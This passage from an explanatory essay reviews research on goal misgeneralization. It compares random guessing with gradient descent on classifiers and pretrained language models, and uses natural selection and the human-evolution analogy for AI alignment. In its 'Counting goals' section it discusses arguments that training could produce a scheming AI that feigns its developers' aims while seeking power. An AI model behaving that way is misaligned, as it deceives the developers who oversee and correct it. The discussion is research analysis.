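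Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, confirm that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose a measure that finds such levels more reliably. When they combine it with a new way of generating levels, the advantage grows as environments get larger. They aim to improve general performance in unfamiliar levels, so the measure still needs to be tested against proxy goals.

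The regret-based methods also need to be able to reach levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, and the reward in those levels must be correct. When no random level distinguished the two, ACCEL succeeded only with edits that could create one that did, for example by moving the cheese. Better feedback on the original levels is a weaker substitute. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare recordings of a mouse in mazes with the cheese in random places. They trained a reward model on its judgements and used that reward model for the last third of the mouse's training, in the original mazes. The mouse did better in seven of ten settings, which differed in how far the cheese could lie from the corner during training. They describe only one mouse with the feedback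 and one without it in each setting, so differences between seeds may account for part of the gain. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the feedback made no difference.

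## Random guessing against gradient descent on the same networks

Researchers can produce small image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to a category, either by gradient descent or by random guessing. These classifiers therefore allow the direct comparison with blind search that the coin and maze experiments lacked.

The procedure, called guess-and-check, draws all of a network's weights at random and discards the network if it mislabels any training image. The draws continue until enough networks have labelled every training image correctly, and the researchers then test these networks on new images. Gradient descent trains other copies of the same network to the same perfect training accuracy, so the experiment compares the two methods at equal training scores.

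Random guessing takes far more attempts as the training set grows. A classifier that sorted images into two categories by coin toss would label all of 16 images correctly once in 65,536 attempts on average, and all of 32 images once in about 4.3 billion. Direct tests have therefore used tiny training sets.

### Training on a few images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested a version of LeNet, an early image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 weights. They used 2 to 32 training images from two categories of either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), and guessed each weight by drawing it uniformly between −1 and 1. This network can label every training image correctly and all 10,000 test images incorrectly, so a perfect training score does not guarantee good performance on new images. Yet the guessed networks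 did about as well on the test images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of examples.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this. Under this hypothesis, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that also do well on new data fill far more of the space than those that don't, so a random draw from the settings that fit will usually land on one that does well. Whether a network generalizes would then depend mostly on its architecture, meaning its size and how its units connect.

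Chiang and colleagues found that the two methods match, but they compared guessed and trained networks only when their losses were similar, after rescaling the weights so that larger weights alone could not lower the loss. They acknowledge in their slides that SGD would otherwise do much better, because most guessed networks have high losses. A classifier scores each category and picks the highest. Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, but the loss that gradient descent reduces also depends on how far ahead that score is. The result therefore depends on whether the networks are compared at equal loss or equal accuracy.

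Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also found that the comparison depends on how the weights are initialized. They produced 2,000 LeNet networks with each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, its networks averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and the guessed networks averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, which scales the starting weights to suit each layer, SGD's networks reached 96.3%. The guessed networks' accuracy hardly changed, so they made more than four times as many errors as SGD's.

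The size of the starting weights affects SGD because large weights produce large outputs. Once such a network labels every training image correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradient almost vanishes. Training then effectively stops, even though some images are only just on the correct side of the boundary between the categories. Smaller starting weights leave a useful gradient, so SGD keeps widening the margin between the images and the boundary. The size of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because in these networks multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number rescales the outputs without changing which is highest.

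Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images. This almost always improved their accuracy on new images. The networks had the same training accuracy, but their losses still differed, and following the slope of the loss led to better solutions.

Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of three kinds of network. Widening the layers improved the networks trained with SGD but left those found by random guessing about the same, which suggests that the improvement came from the search. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse, and the SGD networks either got worse or stayed the same, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed networks improved with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced that pattern when they rescaled the loss as the earlier study had, but the trend reversed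 when they used their own rescaling method.

### Larger training sets

Guessing weights at random until a network fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) approximates random guessing with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches the behaviour of randomly drawn networks as their layers become infinitely wide. The paper compares this approximation with SGD on a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 1.85 million weights. The task was to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, with 10,000 images for training and 100 for testing.

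Mingard and colleagues treated each possible set of answers to the 100 test images as a separate function. There are about 10³⁰ of these, and a network this large could fit the training data while computing any of them. In a million samples from each method, the same few dozen functions accounted for 90% of the results. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the SGD results and 99.96% of the simulated guesses.

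The average error was 1.61% for simulated guessing and 1.88% for SGD, which stopped as soon as it fitted the training images. Adagrad, a variant of SGD, reached 1.53% when training continued for 64 more passes through the data. On a set of 301 ionosphere measurements, Adam, another variant, had an error of 4.59%, compared with 5.41% for simulated guessing. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main influence on which function training finds, and that the optimizer makes a smaller difference. However, their method assumes very wide layers, and they note that another group found larger differences when it sampled networks of finite width.

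The size of the training set may explain why guessing did so badly with 16 images and so well with 10,000. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested this idea on networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. It used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk from statistical physics, to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. The walk flips a few weights at a time and is more likely to move to combinations currently estimated to be rare. Each visit raises the estimate for that combination, and the walk continues until it visits all combinations about equally often. Random guessing would almost certainly give the test accuracy that is most common among networks that fit the training set perfectly.

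The table gives the results for the basic network on ten categories of digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Gradient descent here used all the training images at every step.

| Data | Training images | Random fitting network | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
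| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

In percentage points, the advantage of gradient descent shrinks by more than half, but the ratio of errors fell on Fashion-MNIST and rose on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images and 1.4 times as many with 600. On MNIST, the ratio went from 1.7 to 2.2. Across all three networks and both forms of gradient descent, the gap in points also widened between 300 and 600 images in four of 12 comparisons. More data clearly make random networks better, but these results don't establish that random guessing would eventually catch up.

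Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used larger training sets and a related sampling method. In many of their tasks, typical networks with a low training loss did at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD, although in one case the advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Gradient descent can also do worse than a random draw. In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare this to cooling molten glass too fast for its particles to settle into an orderly state. They found that gradient methods can trap a network in a solution that fails on new data, even though typical networks that fit the training data do well. An optimizer that moved more freely through the space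 of weights avoided the delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data.

### Why random networks do so well

Mingard and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what guess-and-check selects. Let P(f) be the chance that random weights compute the function f, and P(S) the chance that random weights fit the training set S. For any function that fits the training set:

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

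P(S) is the same for every function, so the training data only remove functions that do not fit them. The remaining functions keep their relative probabilities from before training, which are set by the architecture. These probabilities differ enormously, and in these experiments functions with few errors tended to be simpler and far more likely.

One reason is that a large network can contain a small one in many ways. Suppose three units per layer are enough to fit the data. In a network with 100 units per layer, three can do this if their incoming weights from the other 97 are close to zero. That restricts about 300 of the 10,000 weights between two layers and leaves the rest almost free. A complicated solution that needs all 100 units would restrict nearly all the weights, so random draws would produce it far less often.

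Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turned this idea into a proof for weights limited to a fixed list of values. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended it to continuous weights. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, then a random fitting network of width W and depth D will, with high probability, have an error rate on new examples of at most about

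w·d·W·D / n

where n is the number of training examples, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A simpler explanation thus lowers the bound even if nobody knows what it is. Madhow and Wang also prove a weaker bound for training sets in which some labels are wrong.

The theorem applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. In the maze with red doors, it would suggest that a randomly drawn agent that fits the training mazes will also do well in other mazes with red doors. It doesn't cover mazes with blue doors.

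Pakman and colleagues describe a related argument about the number of attempts. If one random network in 1,000 computes the true function, guessing will try about 1,000 functions on average before finding it, so few wrong functions get a chance to fit the training data by luck. If the true function turns up once in a billion draws, many more wrong ones get that chance, and excluding them takes more training data. Needing many attempts is a sign that the architecture seldom produces the true function, but the extra attempts do no harm in themselves.

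Measurements of volume also fit this account. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) trained an image classifier to fit its training data but do badly on a separate set of images. The region of weight space where networks behave like this one was smaller than the corresponding region for a normally trained network. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimated the chance of drawing a near-equivalent at random as 1 in 10^360,000,000. So even if random guessing would favor much the same solutions as gradient descent, it could not find them in practice.

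Scherlis and Belrose doubt that training chooses among fitting networks exactly in proportion to volume. They find it more plausible that the rule holds roughly between separate regions of low loss, while the optimizer determines where within a region training ends up. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, suggest that worse solutions take up much more volume than better ones when data are scarce. Networks trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fit a 1% sample of them, but training on that sample never leads to these networks.

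### Random changes to pretrained language models

Random guessing becomes practical for large models if it starts from weights that training has already found. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) typically made several thousand copies of a pretrained language model, each with small random changes to all its weights. They scored each copy on a set of training problems, kept the best 50 and combined their answers to each new problem by vote. They generated each copy independently of the others, so the search was random guessing around weights found by gradient descent.

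With models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method mostly matched or beat evolution strategies and two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, on mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. Gan and Isola gave each method equal training compute, but in the main comparison with reinforcement learning, their method ran 50 models for each question while the others ran one. Keeping only the best copy worked much less well. On an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, voting over 50 answers raised the accuracy of all three other methods to about 79%.

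Some of the gain was superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model gained 19.0 percentage points by putting its answers in the format the checker required and 12.3 points by solving problems it had previously got wrong. It lost 0.7 points on problems it had previously got right. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning also came from formatting.

The method failed on networks without pretraining and on a very small pretrained model. Gan and Isola found that a larger share of random changes improved performance on a task as model size increased. They argue that good solutions are so common around a large pretrained model that the choice of search method matters little, but finding such a model may still require a directed search.

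They also scored 500 altered copies of each model on seven tasks. The changes that most helped one task tended to hurt others, and the copies' rankings on different tasks were less similar in larger models. Selecting copies by their score on one task can therefore favour copies that behave quite differently on other tasks. These tests measured task skill and did not examine what goals the models might have.

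### Which solutions a search can reach

Hubinger and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that guiding a search affects which goal it finds. A local search can reach a solution only through a series of improving steps, and a proxy goal may form first because it needs fewer working parts than the intended goal. A small example shows when gradient descent and random guessing would differ for these reasons.

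Suppose an agent needs part A to pursue a proxy, and both A and B to pursue the intended goal. Each part occurs independently in 1% of random networks. Out of 10,000 random networks, about 99 have A without B, and about one has both. If the two goals earn equal training scores, a blind search returns a proxy agent 99% of the time. A local search that acquires A first also stops at the proxy, because adding B would not raise its score. Both searches favour the proxy because it needs fewer parts.

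The result is different if B adds a little to the score once A is present. A blind search needs about 10,000 draws to find an agent with both parts, and until then its best candidate will usually have the proxy goal. A search that changes one part at a time and keeps improvements needs about 100 tries for A and another 100 for B. Gradient descent could be faster still. Directed search therefore makes the intended goal easier to reach, if training continues after the proxy has formed.

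A local search can also do worse than a blind one. If B lowers the score until a third part, C, is in place, the local search will stay with the proxy, while the blind search can still find all three parts together, though only once in a million draws.

In the experiments with classifiers, SGD improved guessed networks that already had perfect training accuracy, much as a local search adds B when B still raises the score. Grokking resembles the case with C, since the search gets stuck at a poor solution. But Mingard and colleagues found that the path made little difference to which function the network learned.

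These experiments don't test whether proxy goals form first, because image classifiers don't have goals in the sense that agents do. The searches differed in accuracy on new images, usually from the same source as the training images, and no one identified separate parts inside the networks or the order in which they formed. Early preferences persisted in Brown and Young's maze agents, which is closer evidence that the path matters for goals, but that study had no blind search for comparison.

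### Counting goals

Hubinger and colleagues make a counting argument that training will probably produce an unintended goal, because such goals outnumber the intended one. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a version of the argument in a report on scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. In that version, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme must have one of a narrower set.

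Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks almost always fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training data and fail elsewhere than fit it and succeed. Yet trained networks usually succeed on new data. Belrose and Pope also reject the principle of indifference, the rule behind the count, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. Its results can change depending on how the possibilities are divided. They also doubt that an AI has an inner goal separate from its behaviour.

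Figures from Mingard and colleagues show how badly an unweighted count of functions can predict test error. Of the roughly 10³⁰ functions that fit their training images, only about one in 10²⁵ makes three errors or fewer on the 100 test images. If all these functions were equally likely, the average would be 50 errors, but SGD and simulated guessing both averaged fewer than two.

One commenter on the forums where the essay appeared agreed that a strict count is very weak because it assumes that all goals are equally likely. The commenter thought a looser version, in which the variety of possible schemers gives some reason for concern, is still weak evidence. Another reply was that networks now succeed on new data because researchers spent years developing methods to make them do so, and nobody has yet done the same work to prevent scheming. The guess-and-check results weaken this reply, since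 random networks do much better than chance without an optimizer. They don't refute it, because researchers also chose the architectures, partly for their success on new data.

A count can describe a blind search correctly if it weights each goal by how often random weights produce it. Let V(g) be the share of random networks that fit the training data and pursue goal g. The chance that a blind search returns g is then

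P(g) = V(g) / (sum of V over all goals that fit)

Suppose the intended goal turns up in three of every million random networks, and 1,000 elaborate proxies each turn up in one of every billion. Counting every goal equally gives the intended goal a chance of about 0.1%. But the proxies together account for only one network in a million, so weighting each goal by its frequency raises that chance to 75%. As with tied scores in the numerical model, more draws do not change this chance.

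Weighting does not always favour the intended goal. If we add one simple proxy that turns up in 27 of every million networks, the chance of getting the intended goal falls from 75% to about 10%. We can't infer V(g) from simplicity alone, because a simple function can be rare, even though any function that random weights produce very often must be simple. The intended goal may also be more complex than a proxy such as moving right.

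For gradient descent, a goal's weight is the share of starting points from which training ends at that goal. Mingard and colleagues found that this share was close to the blind-search weight for the functions their classifiers computed, while Peleg and Hein found large differences when there were few training images. Neither study measured either weight for an agent's goals. We therefore cannot infer how likely gradient descent is to produce an unintended goal from a count of possible goals, or conclude that the risk is small because classifiers succeed on familiar kinds of images.

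## Natural selection and the motives of animals and people

Natural selection is the largest blind search known. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organisms that carry them, and the only score is how many descendants those organisms leave.

Natural selection has produced animals that seek food, warmth and mates, including humans, who understand reproductive success but rarely treat it as the purpose of life. If we treat reproductive success as the intended goal, these motives are proxies, and a blind search appears to have instilled the wrong goals. Whether the blindness of the search is responsible depends on why the proxies exist. Selection may gain too little information to produce anything better, or proxies may be the best motives for an animal with limited knowledge. In the second case, a directed search would produce them too.

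### Information gained per generation

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured in bits the genetic information that selection adds. He defined the genetic information in an organism by how improbable its genes would be without selection. Suppose one in 1,000 members of a population carries a gene variant. If the variant has no effect on fitness, it has a one in 1,000 chance of spreading to everyone by luck. If selection makes it spread to everyone instead, the population gains log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

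These gains have a price, because a variant can spread only if organisms without it leave fewer descendants. Kimura found that the information gained per generation is proportional to this loss of fitness, L, which he called the substitutional load:

bits per generation = L / ln 2

Kimura estimated L at 0.199, which gives about 0.29 bits per generation. At that rate, the 10-bit variant would use up 35 generations of selection. He put the total since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, at roughly 100 million bits, or 12.5 megabytes.

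Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a much looser limit. They compared the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes with and without selection, and showed that a population can gain at most this many bits per generation:

k · N · C

N is the number of individuals, and k is 1 in asexual species and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies within the population:

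C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g

Here x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If half the population had all the offspring, each with the same number, C would be 1.

For a sexual population of 10,000 with C = 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's figure. At this rate, a million generations could specify a tenth of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

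The two limits differ so much because strong selection gains much less information per unit of C than weak selection can. In the extreme case, only carriers of a new variant reproduce, so the variant takes over in one generation and the population gains one bit per unit of C. Weak selection shifts the odds slightly over many generations and can gain up to N bits per unit. Kimura's calculation left out chance, so it described only strong selection.

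Even the looser limit allows only 0.06 bits per individual (600 bits divided among 10,000), and a larger population doesn't raise that figure, because N cancels out. Gradient descent, by contrast, gets a slope for every weight from a single batch of examples. Slopes and bits of genetic information are different quantities, so we can't express the gap as a ratio, but natural selection clearly gets very little guidance from each life.

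### Differences too small for selection

Luck also affects which organisms reproduce. An animal with excellent genes may die in a flood, and a less fit neighbour may happen to have many surviving young. Biologists call the resulting random changes in gene frequencies genetic drift.

Drift limits how small a flaw selection can remove. Lynch, Trickovic and Kempes (2022) explain in *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* that, in species with two copies of each gene, selection becomes ineffective when a mutation's disadvantage falls below about 1/(2Nₑ). Nₑ, the effective population size, is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of drift, and is usually far below the actual number of individuals. With an Nₑ of 10,000, roughly the smallest that biologists have observed, the limit is 0.00005, or a loss of one descendant in 20,000.

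The limit is gradual. Let s be the fitness lost for each copy of a harmful mutation, and let S = 4Nₑs. The standard formula compares the mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population with that of a mutation that has no effect:

relative chance = S / (e^S − 1)

The table applies the formula to an Nₑ of 10,000. Its last column assumes that the better and worse versions of the gene mutate into each other equally often.

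| Fitness lost, s | Chance of spreading, relative to a neutral mutation | Share of time with the better version, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.00005 | 31% | 88% |
| 0.00015 | 1.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.0005 | less than 0.00001% | almost 100% |

The last column describes an equilibrium, so more generations do not improve it. A slightly misdirected appetite that left its bearers with one fewer descendant in 200,000 would be present almost half of the time. If Nₑ were a million, selection would remove the same flaw almost completely. Adding individuals who compete at the same time therefore improves the search by letting selection remove smaller flaws. This is the same resolution problem as in the numerical model, except that the cause is luck in reproduction rather than a test that is too short.

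Such small effects are common. Lynch and colleagues cite estimates, mostly from animals, that 10% to 40% of mutations reduce fitness by less than 0.00001. They compiled maximum growth rates for almost 1,000 species. Among animals and other eukaryotes that feed on organic matter, the maximum rate falls by about 37% for each tenfold increase in body mass, and Nₑ falls at a similar rate. They suggest that larger species grow more slowly partly because drift lets slightly harmful mutations accumulate. But they can't derive the size of the decline from their theory, and growth rates are only indirect evidence about motives.

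A motive probably depends on many genes, which weakens the argument from drift. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 with 1,000 genes, each of which had a favoured version with a 1% advantage. That is below the drift limit for a population this small (2.5%, because the simulated organisms had one copy of each gene). The results imply that a typical gene was in its favoured version about 67% of the time, compared with 50% without selection. The average individual therefore had about 670 favoured versions instead of 500, a total that random genomes would almost never reach. Selection can thus strengthen an appetite considerably even when it barely affects any single gene.

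Selection can also stop at a poor solution for reasons unrelated to drift. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) discuss a standard model in which a population accepts one beneficial mutation at a time until no single change would help. If genes act independently, the population always reaches the best possible genome, usually after changing about 75% of the sites. If the effect of every site depends on every other site, it stops after about ln(3L − 1) mutations, where L is the number of sites, which is about 17 mutations for a bacterium with 5 million sites.

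Real genomes lie between these extremes. In the second case, a further change at any site would be harmful, even though 17 changes have left almost the entire sequence random. So a trait that selection now preserves may still be far from the best one possible.

### Proxies that work

Small flaws and dead ends might explain why motives are slightly wrong, but they don't explain why animals have so many motives other than reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain these motives as useful proxies. They prove that caring only about descendants is best for an agent that fully understands how its actions affect how many it will have. If its understanding is imperfect, selection will generally favour a liking for the actions themselves, such as eating or having sex.

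In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a meal. Its chance of success, meaning that it survives long enough to reproduce, is p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent sees imperfect signals of both chances, from which it forms an estimate, δ, of the difference p − q. It values success at 1 and the act of eating at y, whatever happens afterwards, so it eats when

y + δ > 0

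The value of y that leads to the most reproduction satisfies

E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

When the agent is indifferent between eating and not eating, the two choices should on average be equally good for reproduction. If the agent's estimates are already right at that point, the best value of y is zero, so it needs no appetite. If it tends to underestimate the benefit of eating at that point, an appetite corrects the error.

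One of their examples shows how much an appetite can help. The agent knows p, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The true value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of it is a random number between 0 and 1. Without an appetite, the agent succeeds 50% of the time. With the best appetite, y = 1/3, it succeeds 52.5% of the time. An agent that knew the true value of q would succeed 55.6% of the time and would need no appetite.

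The appetite thus recovers almost half of what the agent loses through ignorance. If fitness is proportional to the chance of success, the appetite raises fitness by about 5%. This is roughly 1,000 times the drift limit for an Nₑ of 10,000, so selection would strongly favour this proxy.

Better knowledge would be even more valuable, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that it is much harder to evolve. A mutation can easily strengthen or weaken a sexual urge. It is far less likely to give an animal the knowledge that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time, and that the chance depends on the partner's age and health. An animal also cannot learn such things by trial and error within its lifetime.

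Samuelson and Swinkels' result depends on assuming that the agent must interpret all its signals by the same rule. If selection could give it a correct rule for each kind of signal, appetites would again be unnecessary. Real animals are more flexible than the model allows, but Samuelson and Swinkels consider it obvious that animals' reasoning is coarse compared with the variety of situations they face.

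The model also predicts that urges should be strongest where the agent's own judgement is least informative, which may be why people can't go more than a few seconds without blinking. An urge corrects the agent's errors, so its strength need not match the importance of the action. An animal that likes sex and understands that courtship leads to it needs no separate urge to court.

A different version of the model explains why nuts on the table are harder to resist than nuts in the pantry. A hunter's judgement that a trip is too dangerous deserves some trust, but a judgement that food is plentiful enough to skip a meal deserves less, because famine may return after many good years. An extra urge to eat that acts only when food is in sight overrides the judgement about skipping a meal without affecting the one about danger, so in this version the resulting inner conflict is part of a useful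 design.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a seminar at Simon Fraser University, describes a similar division of labour. Evolution has established over a long history that food is beneficial, but only the individual can find out where food is today. An inherited desire for food combines the two kinds of information.

Hubinger and colleagues describe proxies as computation that the outer search has already done. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of having children 20 years later. Pain spares the child this calculation, so it can think about other things. Hubinger and colleagues expect this advantage to be larger in more complex environments, which also offer more potential proxies.

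They add that everything innate has to be encoded in DNA, which has limited room to specify a brain. Peck and Waxman estimate the human genome at about 700 megabytes. Small changes would typically be harmful in at least 7% of it, or about 49 megabytes. A desire to spread one's DNA would require an inborn concept of DNA, and nothing early humans could see or feel would have helped them form one. Hunger and pain take much less information to specify because they are tied to signals the body already produces.

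Gradient descent has no such channel, because it sets each weight of a network directly. But the saving in computation could still favour proxies in a trained network. In both cases, a proxy is useful only while its relationship to the intended goal remains stable.

### Mayflies on an asphalt road

The mayfly *Ephoron virgo* shows what can happen when that relationship no longer holds. The adults live for only a few hours. After mating, the females fly upstream and lay their eggs on the river. The flight makes up for the distance the current will carry the eggs. Like many aquatic insects, they recognize water by the horizontally polarized light it reflects, which is light whose waves vibrate in a horizontal plane. Dark, smooth asphalt reflects the same kind of light.

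*Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) describes 23 mass swarms observed over two summers at a lit bridge over the Danube in northern Hungary. The lamps drew the mayflies up from the river, and the road surface then prompted the females to lay their eggs. About 99% of the dead mayflies on the bridge were female. Eggs laid on dry asphalt do not hatch, so the females that laid there left no offspring.

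The researchers also placed lights above the river on four nights and identified about 150,000 mayflies in photographs. Depending on the night, horizontally polarized light attracted 5 to 10 times as many mayflies as unpolarized light of the same intensity. Earlier reports from other sites include one of 1.5 million mayflies on a lit road in a single night.

The females fly and lay their eggs as skilfully as before, but the cue they follow now leads them to a place where they cannot reproduce successfully. They clearly resemble the agent that runs past the coin, although a mayfly may only be responding to light, without anything we would call a goal.

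The likely reason for this failure is that polarized light reliably indicated water until people built roads, and this mayfly has had only one generation a year in which to adapt. Drift can't explain the failure, because losing every egg is a disadvantage 20,000 times as large as the smallest one that selection can reliably remove when Nₑ is 10,000.

*Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap* points out that selection against such behaviour should be strong, so these traps should not last long. Moths in cities, for example, have already evolved a weaker attraction to lamps. But a trap may persist if the response is so fixed in an animal's development that it cannot easily change, and a population may collapse before it adapts.

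Rapid adaptation can create a trap. *Plantago species are emerging model organisms for functional genomics and stress biology* describes a study by Singer and Parmesan of a butterfly population that evolved a preference for laying its eggs on a plant that cattle ranchers had brought in. When ranching stopped and other plants took over, the butterflies died out, although their original host plant was abundant. The preference had suited the conditions under which selection produced it, and a more efficient search for the same score could have established it sooner.

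### What evolution implies about trained AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, infer from human evolution that training a mind on a goal does not instil that goal. Selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, the spread of a person's genes through their own offspring and those of relatives. Hunger and sexual desire promoted this fitness in ancestral conditions. When people became able to reason about fitness, they did not adopt it as their aim, but kept the desires and invented contraception. Yudkowsky stresses that the criterion for selection was simple and exact, so an accurate training score would not be enough to prevent the same outcome in AI.

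Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI risk, replies that fitness is a measure of selection, not its target. A breeder who mates the palest moths is selecting for pale wings. In Sotala's example, each copy of the gene for pale wings leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the gene for dark wings leaves 32.5. These numbers are the fitnesses of the two genes, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths.

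In nature, the favoured trait can also change. When soot blackened English cities, birds found pale moths more easily and selection favoured dark ones. When the air became cleaner, selection favoured pale moths again. Sotala argues that humans were selected for a mixture of desires, including one for children, and that most people still act on them. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, only 22% had no children and did not want any.

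One reader objected that a man could have hundreds of children with very little effort by donating sperm. Most men could easily work this out, yet almost none donate. Sotala answered that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so there had been no selection for using them.

The two sides largely agree that past conditions shaped human motives and that the motives persisted when their consequences changed. Sotala's description would fit the coin-running agent equally well. Training reinforced running to the right, and the agent still runs to the right, although its designer wanted it to reach the coin. Sotala also points out that developers, unlike nature, can keep the target of selection the same throughout. However, the coin-running agent's reward never changed, and it still learned a proxy.

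The AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes make a different objection. Selection acted on genomes, which determine a brain's general layout, its learning rules and its innate rewards, such as sweetness and the relief of pain. Each brain then learned habits and values over a lifetime, and selection never adjusted those directly. They therefore think training a network is more like a person learning from innate rewards, and selection is more like developers choosing the network's design, learning algorithm and reward.

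This objection removes much of the support that evolution seemed to give Yudkowsky's conclusion, but it doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. People come to value many things that their innate rewards reinforce, but many would refuse a drug that stimulated those rewards directly. So even in the closer parallel, the learner doesn't simply adopt reward as its goal.

Zack Davis's *The Standard Analogy* presents the dispute as a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia points out that selective breeding mostly works, since people have bred loyal dogs and meaty livestock. Doomimir replies with cases where it backfired. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop got aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae instead of having fewer young.

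In both cases, the breeders' criterion rewarded the unwanted behaviour, so both are closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization. Simplicia concludes that a careful breeder could have anticipated the result. She also thinks that aliens studying early humans could have predicted that the humans' descendants would care more about sex and sugar than about gene frequencies.

Simplicia mainly argues that language models get far more feedback in training than animals got from evolution. Fitness is a sparse signal because it depends on which genes spread, not on whether an animal does the right thing at each moment. Developers can train a language model on billions of examples of the output they want, which leaves far fewer possible solutions. Doomimir answers that a good future might require 100 bits of precision in an AI's goals, or one possibility in about 10³⁰, and that existing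 methods supply only a few of those bits. Simplicia doubts that the target is so narrow, and neither character has a measurement to support their estimate.

More feedback helps only if some of it distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy. Feedback can also be sparse without the search being blind. For example, the coin-running agent's reward was sparse, but a gradient determined every change to its weights.

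A critic writing on an AI safety forum in 2026 developed the objection about two levels of learning, arguing that a genome probably cannot guarantee that every adult, whatever their upbringing, will hold a highly abstract goal. Selection's failure to produce such a genome is therefore very weak evidence about training a network's weights directly. That failure would be more relevant if developers tried to instil a goal by choosing only the network's design and training settings. The critic also argued that we now have enough direct evidence from AI systems not to need the analogy.

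A commenter replied that evolution was only one example of a more general argument from underspecification. The coin and maze experiments support that argument without relying on biology.

### Which claims depend on blindness

Two of the claims about natural selection depend on selection being blind. Each life provides little information because selection acts only on how many descendants an organism leaves, and drift hides small differences in that number. Gradient descent is also noisy, but it doesn't rely on the number of surviving copies to measure the value of each change. We can therefore infer little from the drift limit about the smallest flaw that training can correct.

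Other claims depend on there being two levels of learning. DNA is a narrow channel because selection can affect an adult's values only through the genome and whatever the brain learns afterwards. This would be true even if mutations were directed by a process that could calculate which genetic changes would increase fitness, because that process still could not edit an adult's values directly.

Proxies are useful when an agent has limited knowledge or computing power and the proxy has been reliable so far, whether or not the search is blind or has two levels. All it took for the mayflies to fail was a situation their ancestors had never encountered. Any local search, including gradient descent, can get stuck where no small change helps.

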